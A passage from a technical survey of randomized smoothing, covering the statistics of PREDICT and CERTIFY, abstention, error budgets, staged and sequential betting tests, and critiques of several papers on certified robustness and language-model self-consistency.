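When two classes are nearly tied, PREDICT rarely returns an answer, and it returns each class about equally often, so about half of its answers are wrong. When ten classes are nearly tied, about 90% of its answers are wrong. With two classes, 100 votes and p_A = 0.51, PREDICT returns the right class with probability 0.00087 and the wrong one with probability 0.00021, so 19% of its answers are wrong. At p_A = 0.55, less than 0.1% of its answers are wrong.

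One can't tell from the votes which of these situations one is in. Suppose PREDICT returns a class after a vote of 67 to 33. With two classes, the top class is (p_A/p_B)³⁴ times as likely to win by this score as to lose by it. That ratio is about 4 if p_A = 0.51 and about a million if p_A = 0.60. To calculate the probability that this particular answer is the top class, one would need to know how common nearly tied inputs are, and PREDICT assumes nothing about that. Voráček makes the same point about confidence intervals, whose guarantee doesn't apply to an individual estimate once it has been made.

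Small differences in wording can hide this. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, the certificate is valid. A run that abstains satisfies this "if … then" statement automatically, so it counts as a success. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) puts the condition first, stating that if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, then with probability 1 − α the guarantee holds. This is naturally read as a claim about the returned certificates alone, which is stronger than what Cohen and colleagues proved.

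On an ordinary test set the difference is small, because nearly tied inputs produce few answers. Across the whole set, the expected number of wrong answers is at most α/coverage times the expected number of answers, and at 99% coverage this factor is barely more than α. The difference matters more for a set of inputs close to the decision boundary, where coverage may be very low.

### A misreading of α as the abstention rate

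Fischer and colleagues also describe PREDICT itself incorrectly. They write that "with probability at most α it will abstain" and that otherwise it will produce the smoothed classifier's prediction. But α bounds the probability of a wrong answer, not the probability of abstaining.

At p_A = 0.55 with 100 votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains 99% of the time. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, it abstained on about 1% of images even with 10,000 votes per image, which is ten times the maximum if α limited the abstention rate.

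Lowering α makes PREDICT abstain more often, because the top class then needs a larger lead over the runner-up, so α is not a limit on the abstention rate. At p_A = 0.55 with 1,000 votes, PREDICT abstains 12% of the time at α = 0.05 and 56% of the time at α = 0.001.

This seems to be a slip in a background section, and Fischer and colleagues' results don't depend on it. They reproduce the algorithm correctly, and when they introduce their own method a page or two later, they explain that soundness means controlling false claims, while the opposite error leads to more abstentions.

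### More votes don't make g right

If f returns the wrong label on 60% of noisy copies of x, that label is g(x), and PREDICT will almost always return it once it has drawn enough samples.

Li and Long prove the corresponding result for self-consistency. If a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the probability that the vote is correct falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. They sampled nine answers from the language model gpt-4.1-mini for each problem in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28% of the problems.

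When Cohen and colleagues raised the number of votes per ImageNet image from 100 to 10,000, the share of images answered correctly rose by 4 percentage points and the share answered incorrectly rose by 7. The extra votes produced answers for many images where the top two classes were close, and most of those answers were wrong.

### One input at a time

The failure rate applies to one run on one input. If PREDICT runs once on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001, the expected number of answers that differ from g(x) is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. This holds even if the runs share the same noise, because adding expected values doesn't require independence. The actual number is probably much lower, since an input's failure rate comes close to α only when its top two classes are nearly tied.

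The limit of 10 is per 10,000 inputs, not per 10,000 answers. If all 10,000 inputs had two classes with p_A = 0.51, and PREDICT used 100 votes on each, we would expect about 11 answers, 2 of them wrong. Rerunning PREDICT on the inputs where it abstained would give it more chances to be wrong, so the limit would no longer hold.

A limit on the expected number of errors also does not guarantee that there are none. If the 10,000 runs were independent and each had an error probability of exactly 0.001, at least one error would be almost certain. To keep the probability of any error across the batch below 0.001, one can divide α by the number of inputs and test each at 0.0000001. By the rule for the number of votes, this raises the constant from 10.8 to 28.4, so each input needs about 2.6 times as many votes for the same chance of an answer.

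Fischer and colleagues say this correction takes too much computation to be practical for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel and each pixel needs its own test. The division alone would raise the number of votes only about 3.4 times, even for a million tests. But in the simple scheme they criticise, one abstention makes the whole image an abstention, so the number of votes needed depends on the pixel with the smallest gap. Some gaps are likely to be very small along the edges between objects.

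## Separate samples for choosing a class and for certifying it

PREDICT returns a class but no radius. To return both, a procedure has to identify the top class and find a lower bound on its vote probability. CERTIFY, the second procedure of Cohen and colleagues, uses a separate set of votes for each task.

1. Run f on n0 noisy copies of x, usually 100, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate. These votes are the selection sample.
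2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate. These votes are the estimation sample.
3. From this count, compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the candidate's vote probability at confidence level 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If σ = 0.5 and the candidate class gets 80,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on its probability at α = 0.001 is about 0.796 and the certified radius is 0.414. The radius would be 0.421 if we knew the probability was exactly 0.8.

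The decision in step 4 is also a one-sided binomial test. The Clopper–Pearson bound for k votes out of n is above 1/2 exactly when a fair coin would give k or more heads in n tosses with probability below α, so CERTIFY abstains unless the test rejects the hypothesis that the candidate's vote probability is at most 1/2. At α = 0.001, the candidate must get at least 66 of 100 votes, or about 50,490 of 100,000.

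### The proof of the guarantee

Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class that g predicts everywhere within the returned radius.

To prove it, suppose someone has already drawn the selection sample, so the candidate is a fixed class c with vote probability p_c. The estimation votes are independent of the selection votes, so the count for c follows Binomial(n, p_c), and the lower bound is at or below p_c with probability at least 1 − α. If it is, and CERTIFY returns an answer, then

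p_c ≥ bound > 1/2.

So c is the top class, and every other class has probability at most 1 − p_c, which is at most 1 − bound. The theorem on the radius then gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). A false certificate is therefore possible only when the bound exceeds p_c, which happens with probability at most α. Since this is true for every candidate, it is also true on average over selection samples.

The proof doesn't require the candidate to be the top class. It holds for any selection rule that doesn't use the estimation votes, even picking a class at random. A bad rule would make CERTIFY abstain more often, but the probability of a false certificate would still be at most α.

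If the candidate is wrong, p_c is below 1/2, because the top class is more likely and the two probabilities add up to at most 1. CERTIFY can then return the candidate only if the bound fails, so

P(CERTIFY returns a wrong class) ≤ P(the candidate is wrong) × α.

The true probability is usually far smaller. A candidate with p_c = 0.45 gets 45,000 of 100,000 votes on average, which is about 35 standard deviations short of the 50,490 it needs.

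Except very close to a tie, a false certificate from CERTIFY nearly always has the right class but too large a radius. For most values of p_A, the lower bound exceeds p_A in close to one run in a thousand, whereas PREDICT's error rate approaches α only near a tie. Even when the bound is too high, the certificate may still be true, because g is often robust beyond the radius given by the formula.

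### Using the same votes twice

Suppose instead that a procedure drew one set of 100 votes and used it both to choose the leading class as its candidate and to compute the same one-sided bound. If two classes are almost exactly tied, each has a probability of 0.0009 of getting 66 or more votes. Whichever class does so is the leader, so the procedure returns an answer with probability 0.0018.

Nearly all of these answers can be false. Half of them name the wrong class, and the other half name the right class with a radius that may be too large, since the true radius can be close to zero. With separate samples, only the candidate class can pass, so the probability is 0.0009.

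PREDICT avoids this problem by using a two-sided p-value, twice the one-sided value. CERTIFY needs only a one-sided test because its candidate class comes from an independent sample. To use one sample for both tasks, one could compute the bound at α/2 instead of α. The leading class would then need 67 of 100 votes, the same number PREDICT requires with two classes.

Reusing the votes that chose a class to certify it at most doubles the rate of false certificates, so halving α is enough to correct for the reuse, for any number of classes. For a class with probability p ≤ 1/2, the probability of getting the required majority is a convex function of p that is zero at p = 0. It is therefore at most 2p times its value at p = 1/2, which is at most α. Adding 2pα over all classes gives at most 2α. If one class has a probability above 1/2, its own bound fails with probability at most α and the other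 classes add less than α, so the total is still below 2α.

Separate samples are convenient but not necessary, and Cohen and colleagues present them as one simple solution. Using the same 100,000 votes for both steps and testing at α/2 would raise the number of votes the leader needs from about 50,490 to about 50,520, but it would make a wrong candidate very unlikely except close to a tie.

### Abstaining because the candidate is wrong

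With p_A = 0.55, p_B = 0.45 and n0 = 100, the wrong class leads in 13.5% of selection samples and the two classes tie in another 4.8%. If CERTIFY breaks ties at random, it picks the wrong class about 16% of the time. It then almost certainly abstains, and a larger n doesn't help because the wrong class's probability is below one half. When CERTIFY picks the right class, that class gets about 55,000 of the 100,000 estimation votes and passes easily, so virtually all abstentions on this input come from picking the wrong class in the first 100 votes.

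With a larger selection sample of n0 = 1,000, the candidate is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and the total number of runs increases by only 0.9%. But 1,000 votes are not enough when the classes are closer to a tie. At p_A = 0.51, the candidate is wrong 42% of the time with 100 selection votes and 26% with 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues kept n0, the number of samples used to choose the class, small because f returned the top class for most noisy samples of most inputs. When the probability of the top class, p_A, is 0.7, the most frequent class among 100 samples is wrong in fewer than one run in 10,000.

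### Abstaining because the majority is too narrow

Even the right candidate can fail certification if p_A is only slightly above 1/2. At α = 0.001, it needs a share of about 1/2 + 1.55/√n of the n votes, which is 51.5% for 10,000 votes and 50.5% for 100,000. With 100,000 votes and the right candidate, CERTIFY returns an answer about 12% of the time at p_A = 0.503 and 91% at p_A = 0.507.

Here a larger n does help, though slowly. With a million votes, the required share is still 50.15%.

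We lose little robustness through these abstentions. At p_A = 0.505 and σ = 0.5, the short formula gives a radius of only 0.006 even if the probability is known exactly, which is less than a change of two brightness levels out of 255 in a single pixel value. The abstentions matter mainly when we count correct answers without requiring any particular radius.

### Abstaining because no class has a majority

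Suppose p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.25 and the other 30% of the votes are scattered over many classes. With 1,000 votes, PREDICT returns the top class almost every time, because the average lead is 200 votes and a lead of about 87 is enough. CERTIFY almost always abstains, however large n is, because p_A is below 1/2.

This happens because the shortcut uses 1 − p_A as the upper bound on the runner-up's probability, p_B. Here that bound is 0.55, which is higher than the top class's probability. With the true p_B, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5.

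This can't happen with two classes, as in the hash certificates of *Double Down on Defense*. It is more likely with many classes, strong noise or a difficult task. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs. It notes that on challenging tasks the top class often doesn't reach the probability needed for certification, so the smoothed classifier abstains more often.

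### Testing for a runner-up

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Maag and colleagues (2024) replace the shortcut with a direct bound on p_B when they can identify the runner-up. They draw 1,000 selection votes and apply PREDICT's test to the two leading classes, abstaining if it fails. They then test the second-placed class against the third, and treat the second-placed class as the runner-up if this test also passes. From 100,000 fresh votes, they compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the runner-up, each at α/2, and use the full formula. If the second test fails, they use the shortcut.

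They chose 1,000 selection votes because this identified a runner-up in about 30% of cases. The other cases gain nothing from the new bound.

Däubener and colleagues state that their certificates are valid with probability at least 1 − α, but their proof supports only 1 − 2α. They prove that the two bounds hold for the two classes the tests select, but the radius formula requires an upper bound on the probability of the strongest rival, whichever class that is. If the tests select the wrong runner-up, a valid bound on its probability may be too low for the true runner-up. The ranking is wrong with probability at most α and the bounds fail with probability at most α, so a certificate is invalid with probability at most 2α, or 0.002 with their α of 0.001.

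The true excess is probably much smaller. The tests are most likely to pick the wrong runner-up when second and third place are nearly tied, but then confusing them hardly changes the bound. With probabilities of 0.205 and 0.200, for example, a test on 1,000 votes picks the wrong class about twice in 10,000 runs. Running each stage at α/2 would restore the stated guarantee.

(The procedure also goes back to the shortcut if the two bounds add up to more than 1. Switching methods after seeing the votes could add to the error, but with Clopper–Pearson bounds this never happens. If the candidate has k votes, the runner-up has at most n − k, and the upper bound for n − k votes is exactly 1 minus the lower bound for k votes.)

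In the original procedure, CERTIFY takes the leader of the selection sample without any test. Only PREDICT uses Hung and Fithian's test, abstaining if the leader isn't clearly ahead. Däubener and colleagues also get this wrong, writing that the first stage of certification applies the test and abstains in that case.

Testing the selection votes makes the procedure abstain more often. At p_A = 0.55 and p_B = 0.45, a test on 1,000 selection votes fails 56% of the time. The original CERTIFY abstains on this input 16% of the time with 100 selection votes, and would abstain less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. The added test therefore rules out many inputs that the estimation sample could have certified, and Proposition 2 holds without it.

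### Bounding p_B without identifying the runner-up

Voráček points out that certification doesn't require knowing which class is the true runner-up. It is enough to compute an upper bound on the runner-up's probability from the count of the class with the most votes in the estimation sample, excluding the candidate. The true runner-up has at most that many votes, so the bound from its own count would be no higher. The computed bound can therefore be too low only if the true runner-up's own bound is too low, which happens with probability at most α/2.

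If a separate sample is used to choose the candidate class, a lower bound on the candidate's probability and an upper bound on its strongest rival's, each with error at most α/2, give a complete certificate with total error at most α. If the candidate is not the top class, its strongest rival is, so when both bounds hold, the lower bound is below the upper one and the procedure abstains. In the example with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, 100,000 votes typically give bounds of about 0.445 and 0.255. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the exact probabilities give.

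Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reject this way of dividing α and argue, with a multinomial counterexample, that the procedure must divide α by the number of classes. Their objection is correct if the intervals for all classes have to hold at once. But a certificate needs only two bounds to hold, one for the candidate and one for its strongest rival, and the procedure fixes both classes before it draws the estimation votes. The counterexample doesn't affect Voráček's argument in that setting.

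### Class-wise intervals and grouped classes

Delattre and colleagues compare the shortcut with two other methods. One is the standard Bonferroni correction, which computes an interval for each of the c classes at α/c. It takes the class with the highest lower bound as the candidate and uses the highest upper bound among the others as the bound on p_B. On ImageNet, each interval has a failure rate of one in a million, which makes it about one and a half times as wide as it would be at one in a thousand.

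*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make models secure, also states the radius using bounds on the two largest class probabilities, and cites Goodman's 1965 method for these bounds. Goodman's intervals cover all classes of a multinomial distribution at once, but they rely on a large-sample approximation, so they lack the exact finite-sample guarantee of Clopper–Pearson bounds.

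Delattre and colleagues introduce class partitioning, which reduces the number of intervals. The method uses the selection sample to choose a candidate class and a runner-up, then puts all remaining classes in one group. As long as this group has more votes than the runner-up, the method keeps removing the group's class with the most votes and treating it separately.

Suppose the selection votes split 45, 25, 12, 10 and 8. The last three classes have 30 votes in total, more than the runner-up's 25, so the method puts the class with 12 in its own group. The remaining two have 18 votes in total and stay together. This leaves four intervals, including the candidate's, each at α/4. Experiments with this method usually had three to five intervals. Voráček's argument applies here too, so α/2 would be enough for the upper bounds, however many groups there were.

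*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) also chooses the candidate on a separate sample. Its procedure lets a filter discard some noisy inputs and divides the failure rate into three equal parts. The first part covers a lower bound for the candidate, and the second covers a lower bound for the candidate and the discarded votes together. Subtracting the second bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the strongest rival, as in the shortcut, but without counting discarded votes as votes for a rival. The third part is split equally among separate upper bounds for all the rivals. The procedure uses either the largest of these separate bounds or the bound from the subtraction, whichever is smaller, so it can certify a class without a majority.

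Discarded votes must still count toward the total, because dividing by the number of retained votes would estimate conditional probabilities, and the ordinary radius formula doesn't hold for those.

The table shows the gap between p_A and p_B at which each method returns a certificate about half the time. The figures are normal approximations for 1,000 classes, 10,000 estimation votes, α = 0.001 and p_A = 0.45, with the right candidate class selected and no filter.

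| Method | Failure rate for each upper bound | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY's shortcut | none needed | no gap is enough |
| Class-wise intervals (standard Bonferroni correction) | 0.000001 | 0.047 |
| Shared among all rivals (*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*) | 0.00000033 | 0.041 |
| Class partitioning with five intervals (Delattre and colleagues) | 0.0002 | 0.035 |
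| Most-voted rival (Voráček) | 0.0005 | 0.033 |

PREDICT needs a gap of about 0.031 with the same number of votes. A procedure that bounds the most-voted rival can therefore certify almost every input of this kind that PREDICT can answer.

### How much the direct bounds recover

The experiments show gains in certified accuracy or radius, but they don't count how many inputs each method rescues from abstention.

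Voráček compared the shortcut with the two-bound method on CIFAR-10 under strong noise (σ = 1). The average certified radius rose 22%, from 0.50 with the shortcut to 0.61 with two bounds. How he divided α between the two bounds made no significant difference. The average combines inputs that the shortcut couldn't certify with inputs that got a larger radius, so it doesn't show how many abstentions disappeared.

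Däubener and colleagues call their improvement minor. They worked mostly at lower noise levels (σ between 0.25 and 0.5) and used the direct bound only when they had identified a runner-up. Judging by their accuracy figures, abstention remained common. For the CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25, the class with the most votes out of 1,000 was correct on 77.9% of the test images, but the certification procedure returned the correct class on only 74.8%. The procedure therefore abstained on roughly 3% of the images even though the leading class was correct. At least some of these abstentions probably come from the added test on the selection sample.

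Delattre and colleagues found that with little noise, the shortcut did better than class-wise intervals, because one class got nearly all the votes and the extra intervals only used up part of α. With strong noise, the votes were more spread out and the class-wise intervals did better. Class partitioning came close to the better method at both extremes and beat both methods at intermediate noise levels. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, where dividing α by 1,000 is most wasteful.

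*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) bounds the difference between the two leading classes directly instead of combining two separate bounds. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points at radii up to 2.0. Liang also reports a certified accuracy of 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where separate bounds certify nothing. These last figures are implausible because even a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius, which a sharper bound can raise only slightly.

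## Retrying after an abstention and testing in stages

After PREDICT abstains, a user can leave the input unanswered, hand it to a person, or draw more votes. Drawing more votes takes only computing time, but the most obvious ways of doing it invalidate the guarantee.

### Running the test again

A user might rerun PREDICT with fresh noise until it answers. Each run returns a wrong class with probability at most α, so the probability of getting a wrong class within k runs is at most kα. At α = 0.001, this bound reaches 10% after 100 runs and is uninformative after 1,000, when it reaches 100%.

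Close to a tie, the actual error also grows almost in proportion to k. With two nearly tied classes and 100 votes per run, each run has a 0.00044 probability of returning each class. Over 100 runs, the user has about an 8.3% chance of getting an answer, and about half of those answers are wrong. The error rate is therefore about 4.2%, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 0.1% for a single run. A user who keeps retrying will eventually get an answer, but it will be wrong about half the time.

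The procedure also wastes votes, because it discards the votes from every run that abstained and keeps only the run with an unusually large lead. At p_A = 0.51, it takes about 930 runs, or 93,000 votes, on average to get an answer, and 19% of the answers are wrong. A single run of PREDICT on all 93,000 votes would return the right class more than 99% of the time and the wrong one almost never.

Rerunning CERTIFY to get a larger radius is risky even far from a tie, because its bound on p_A is too high in about one run in a thousand. If the user runs it 100 times and keeps the largest radius, there is a nearly 10% chance that this radius comes from a bound that is too high.

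### Adding votes and testing again

Adding new votes to the old ones and testing the total seems more sensible because it uses all the evidence. However, each extra test at the same α gives a lead that arose by chance another opportunity to pass.

If the user tests at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 votes, each time at α = 0.001, a near-tie between two classes produces a wrong answer about 0.18% of the time. Testing after every vote up to 100,000 raises this to roughly 2%, by a normal approximation. With no limit on the votes, a tie always produces an answer, because the lead needed to pass after n votes is about 3.29 × √n, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a random walk strays, chance alone will eventually produce such a lead.

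Voráček describes the failure rate α as a budget. The first test uses all of it, so none is left for a second test, however inconclusive the first result was. A retry is therefore valid only if it was planned before the first test.

### Splitting α over a fixed number of stages

The simplest plan is to set a maximum number of tests, s, and run each at α/s. The probability that any of them gives a false result is then at most α, even if the tests share votes.

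In the earlier example with p_A = 0.55 and p_B = 0.45, CERTIFY abstains 16% of the time because its 100 selection votes pick the wrong class. Allowing two complete runs at α/2 each reduces the abstention rate to about 2.6%, and the candidate needs only about 30 more of the 100,000 estimation votes.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, test in stages to reduce the number of votes needed. Their procedure, CERTIFYADP, checks whether it can certify a radius r that the user sets in advance. It chooses a candidate class as CERTIFY does, then runs up to s stages with increasing numbers of votes, usually 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. At each stage it does the following:

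1. Draw fresh votes and compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability with failure rate α/s. If the bound supports radius r, return the candidate.
2. Otherwise, before the last stage, compute an upper bound with failure rate β/(s − 1). If even this bound doesn't support radius r, abstain.
3. If neither bound settles the matter, go on to the next stage. After the last stage, abstain.

The second failure rate, β, limits how often the procedure abandons a candidate early when that candidate meets the requirement. This mistake causes an unnecessary abstention but never a false certificate.

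The last stage uses 120,000 votes instead of 100,000 to make up for the smaller α. If they are unanimous, they support almost exactly the same radius as 100,000 unanimous votes in CERTIFY.

On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the first stage settled 75.4% of the images, the second 16.0% and the third 5.6%. The remaining 3.0% went to the last stage and used nearly three quarters of all the votes. The average was about 4,900 votes per image, a twentieth of the usual number.

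The saving was only sixfold at r = 0.75. Even 1,000 unanimous votes at α/4 support a radius of just 0.60, so the first two stages can reject an image but can't certify one.

CERTIFYADP returns the same abstention symbol whether it has ruled out the radius or used up its votes. An early abstention gives information only about the candidate class, which may be the wrong one.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

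With a confidence sequence, the number of stages doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The sequence gives an interval for the vote probability after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true value, so the user can check the interval at any time and stop for any reason.

One of Voráček's two constructions still splits α over infinitely many tests. It computes a new interval after 2, 4, 8, 16, … votes, with failure rates α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20, …, which add up to α. Between these points it keeps the last interval. By 65,536 votes, the failure rate for a single interval has fallen to α/272, which only about doubles the number of votes needed for a given width.

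The other construction uses betting to test the claim that the candidate's vote probability is p. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each vote, divides all their money between "the next vote is for the candidate" and "it isn't". A correct bet on the candidate pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If the claim is true, these odds are fair, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1 however they divide the money. If the claim is false, a good bettor's wealth tends to grow large.

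Ville's inequality limits the probability that a bettor's wealth ever grows large in a fair game. Suppose a bettor starts with wealth 1 and stops as soon as it reaches 1/α. Stopping doesn't make a fair game profitable, so their expected wealth is still 1. Their wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if they reach the target, so if the probability of reaching it were above α, their expected wealth would be above α × 1/α = 1. The probability of ever reaching 1/α is therefore at most α, even if the bettor checks after every vote. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same inequality to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, and contrasts such repeated checking with p-values, which require a sample size fixed in advance.

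Voráček's bettor stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of its wealth on the candidate, where H is the number of votes for the candidate among the t votes so far. Suppose the claim is p = ½ and every vote goes to the candidate. The first bet splits the wealth evenly between the candidate and the other classes, so wealth stays at 1. The second bet puts 75% on the candidate and raises wealth to 1.5, the third puts 83% on it and raises wealth to 2.5, and the fourth raises wealth to 4.4. A fifth vote for another class would reduce wealth to 0.9, but if the votes remain unanimous, wealth passes 1,000 at the thirteenth vote, which rejects p = ½ at α = 0.001.

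The bettor's stakes depend only on the votes, so the same record of votes gives the wealth for every possible p. The confidence sequence drops each p for which the bettor's wealth has reached 1/α. Only one of these values is the true p, and the wealth for that value reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so α doesn't need to be divided among the claims.

Because the sequential test allows checking the votes at any time, it requires a larger majority than CERTIFY does at the same number of votes. After 100 votes, the candidate needs 72, compared with 66 in CERTIFY. After 100,000 votes, it needs about 50,800 instead of 50,490. But the sequential test can stop early when the evidence is clear. With two classes and p_A = 0.55, it needs roughly 2,000 votes on average, whereas PREDICT needs about 3,200 to answer 99% of the time.

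### What an abstention means in a sequential test

The user again wants to know whether an input has a certified radius of at least r. By the short formula, this requires p_A to be at least Φ(r/σ). When CERTIFY returns a smaller radius or abstains, the user can't tell from the output whether p_A is too low or the sample was too small to show that p_A is high enough.

Voráček's sequential test declares the probability above or below the threshold, or takes another vote. With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.691. If the test reaches the hundredth vote undecided, it then certifies the radius if the candidate has at least 88 votes, declares that the radius cannot be certified if it has at most 48, and otherwise continues. The failure rate α covers both kinds of wrong declaration.

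The test abstains only if the user's budget of votes runs out first. This means "not yet decided", and the user may extend the budget later without using any more of α. They must keep the old votes and accumulated wealth, though, because starting again with a wealth of 1 would be another rerun.

"Out of reach" describes only what the formula can certify for the candidate class. The smoothed classifier may still be robust at radius r, and if the selection sample picked the wrong class, the declaration applies to that class.

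If the probability equals the threshold, neither declaration is true, and with probability at least 1 − α the test never stops. If the probability is very close to the threshold but not equal to it, the test stops but may need an enormous number of votes. CERTIFYADP, by contrast, always stops, so it has to abstain on any input that needs more votes than its last stage provides.

Most inputs are not that close. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5, Voráček's betting method needed an average of 531 votes to reach a decision on an image, against 1,976 for the staged method of Horváth and colleagues. With a retrained network, the averages were 2,206 and 4,150, so the reduction depends a good deal on the model.

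### Sequential tests for the leading class

Voráček's test compares one probability with a fixed threshold, but a sequential version of PREDICT would have to establish that one class is more likely than all the others. In the smoothing literature, *RRISE* (2026) still cites Voráček's work for confidence sequences. Since 2025, however, several authors have developed tests of the leading class for language models. A language model's sampled answers are votes, as the sampled class predictions are in smoothing, so the same statistics apply to both.

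The leading answer can change during the run, which complicates testing in stages. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) first tried Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the classical test for choosing between two hypotheses using one observation at a time. It worked well in practice, but its guarantee requires hypotheses fixed in advance, and theirs changed whenever another answer took the lead.

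They solve this by running a separate betting game for each answer, against the claim that its probability is at most ½, so it doesn't matter if the leading answer changes. To share α among the games, they require more wealth from answers that appear later. At α = 0.001, the first answer needs 2,000, the second 6,000 and the third 12,000. Applied to smoothing, this would certify a majority class without a selection sample. If the budget runs out before any answer reaches its threshold, their method returns an uncertified answer, whereas a smoothed classifier would have to abstain.

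The Martingale Majority Certificate in *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) doesn't require a majority. Before each vote, it places one bet on the current leader against the runner-up and another on the leader against all the remaining answers together. It stops when the wealth from each series of bets has reached 1/α. If the budget runs out first, it returns the leader with the label "abstained" and an estimated bound on the error.

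The proof seems to have a gap. The theorem assumes that at every vote the current leader is no more likely than the rival it faces. If the lead alternates between the top class and another class, this assumption fails for part of the run, so the claimed limit on the probability of returning a wrong class doesn't follow directly.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the class to be tested before any votes arrive. A bettor plays that class against each rival, and only the game against the runner-up needs checking, because the bettor's wealth is lowest there. If the fixed class is not the top class, some rival is at least as likely, and the bettor's wealth against that rival reaches the test's threshold with probability at most α. Two further tests allow for answers that have not yet appeared, so *CITE* splits α among the three tests.

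CITE comes closest to a sequential PREDICT. A selection sample could supply the class, and a classifier's list of classes is known, so CITE's two further tests would be unnecessary and the remaining test could use all of α. CITE also needs the weakest condition of the three methods. Suppose the top class has probability 0.32, the runner-up has 0.08, and many smaller classes share the other 0.60. Singh and Chowdhury's method can't certify the top class because 0.32 is below ½, and the Martingale Majority Certificate can't because 0.32 is below 0.60. CITE and PREDICT can both certify it.

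All of these methods need many votes when the gap is small. Ota and colleagues prove an upper bound on CITE's expected number of votes that grows roughly as one over the square of the gap. At an exact tie, CITE runs forever with probability at least 1 − α.

### Several tests in one prediction

Splitting α also works when the tests check different things about the same input. ACES, a system from *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), combines an accurate ordinary network, called the core network, with a less accurate but robust smoothed classifier. A second smoothed classifier, the selector, chooses which of the two to use for each input. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, one setting of the selector gave 80.0% accuracy on unperturbed images and 28.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The core network alone had 83.4% accuracy on unperturbed images and no certificates.

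The core network needs no votes, but the selector and the smoothed classifier do. ACES tests each of them at α/2 and applies these rules:

- If the selector's test favours the smoothed classifier and that classifier's own test passes, return its class.
- If the selector's test favours the core network, return the core network's class.
- If the selector is undecided but the smoothed classifier's test passes and its class matches the core network's, return that class.
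- Otherwise abstain.

The third rule avoids some abstentions without weakening the error guarantee. When both models give the same class, it doesn't matter which one the selector would have chosen. ACES therefore abstains only when the selector is undecided and the two models disagree, or when the answer depends on a smoothed classifier whose vote is too close. A false answer requires at least one of the two tests to be wrong, which happens with probability at most α/2 + α/2 = α.

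The second rule requires both that the selector's votes favour the core network and that the selector's test is significant, but the published pseudocode for prediction returns the core network's class if the votes favour it *or* the test is significant. If the pseudocode were followed literally, a lead of one vote would be enough, and the guarantee would fail whenever the selector is close to a tie and the models disagree. The "or" is probably a misprint, because the corresponding line in the certification algorithm has "and".

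## How often smoothed classifiers abstain

A smoothed classifier abstains more often when more of its inputs produce close votes. Published abstention rates range from 0% to 78%. Some abstentions happen because the procedure drew too few votes, and drawing more would remove them. Others happen because the noise leaves no class with a majority or leaves two classes almost tied, in which case more votes help little or not at all.

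### Why heavier noise causes more abstentions

Noise hides the features that f relies on. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise is a quarter of the full range at σ = 0.25 and the whole range at σ = 1. As features disappear, the votes spread over more classes. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), who studied smoothing with input-dependent noise levels, describe this as more classes coming within reach of the noise.

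Suppose the input is a single number x, in the middle of a band of width 1 where f returns class A. f returns B below the band and C above it. The vote probabilities then depend on σ as follows.

| σ | Class A | B and C, each | PREDICT with enough votes | CERTIFY with enough votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 2% | returns A | returns A |
| 0.5 | 68% | 16% | returns A | returns A |
| 1 | 38% | 31% | returns A | abstains |
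| 2 | 20% | 40% | abstains | abstains |

At σ = 1, class A is still the most likely but has no majority, so CERTIFY abstains however many votes it draws. At σ = 2, B and C are equally likely and ahead of A, so PREDICT abstains too. If x were slightly off-centre, one of them would be more likely than the other, and PREDICT would return it given enough votes. As σ rises, the result for the same input can therefore change from a right answer to an abstention and then to a wrong answer.

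Noise with the same σ degrades small images more than large ones. Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels wide to 56 by averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels divides σ by four, so 0.5 becomes 0.125. An image originally 56 pixels wide has no extra pixels to average. Cohen and colleagues compare images of these two sizes to show that larger images tolerate more noise. Abstention rates on ImageNet and on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 are therefore hard to compare, even at equal σ.

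### PREDICT on ImageNet

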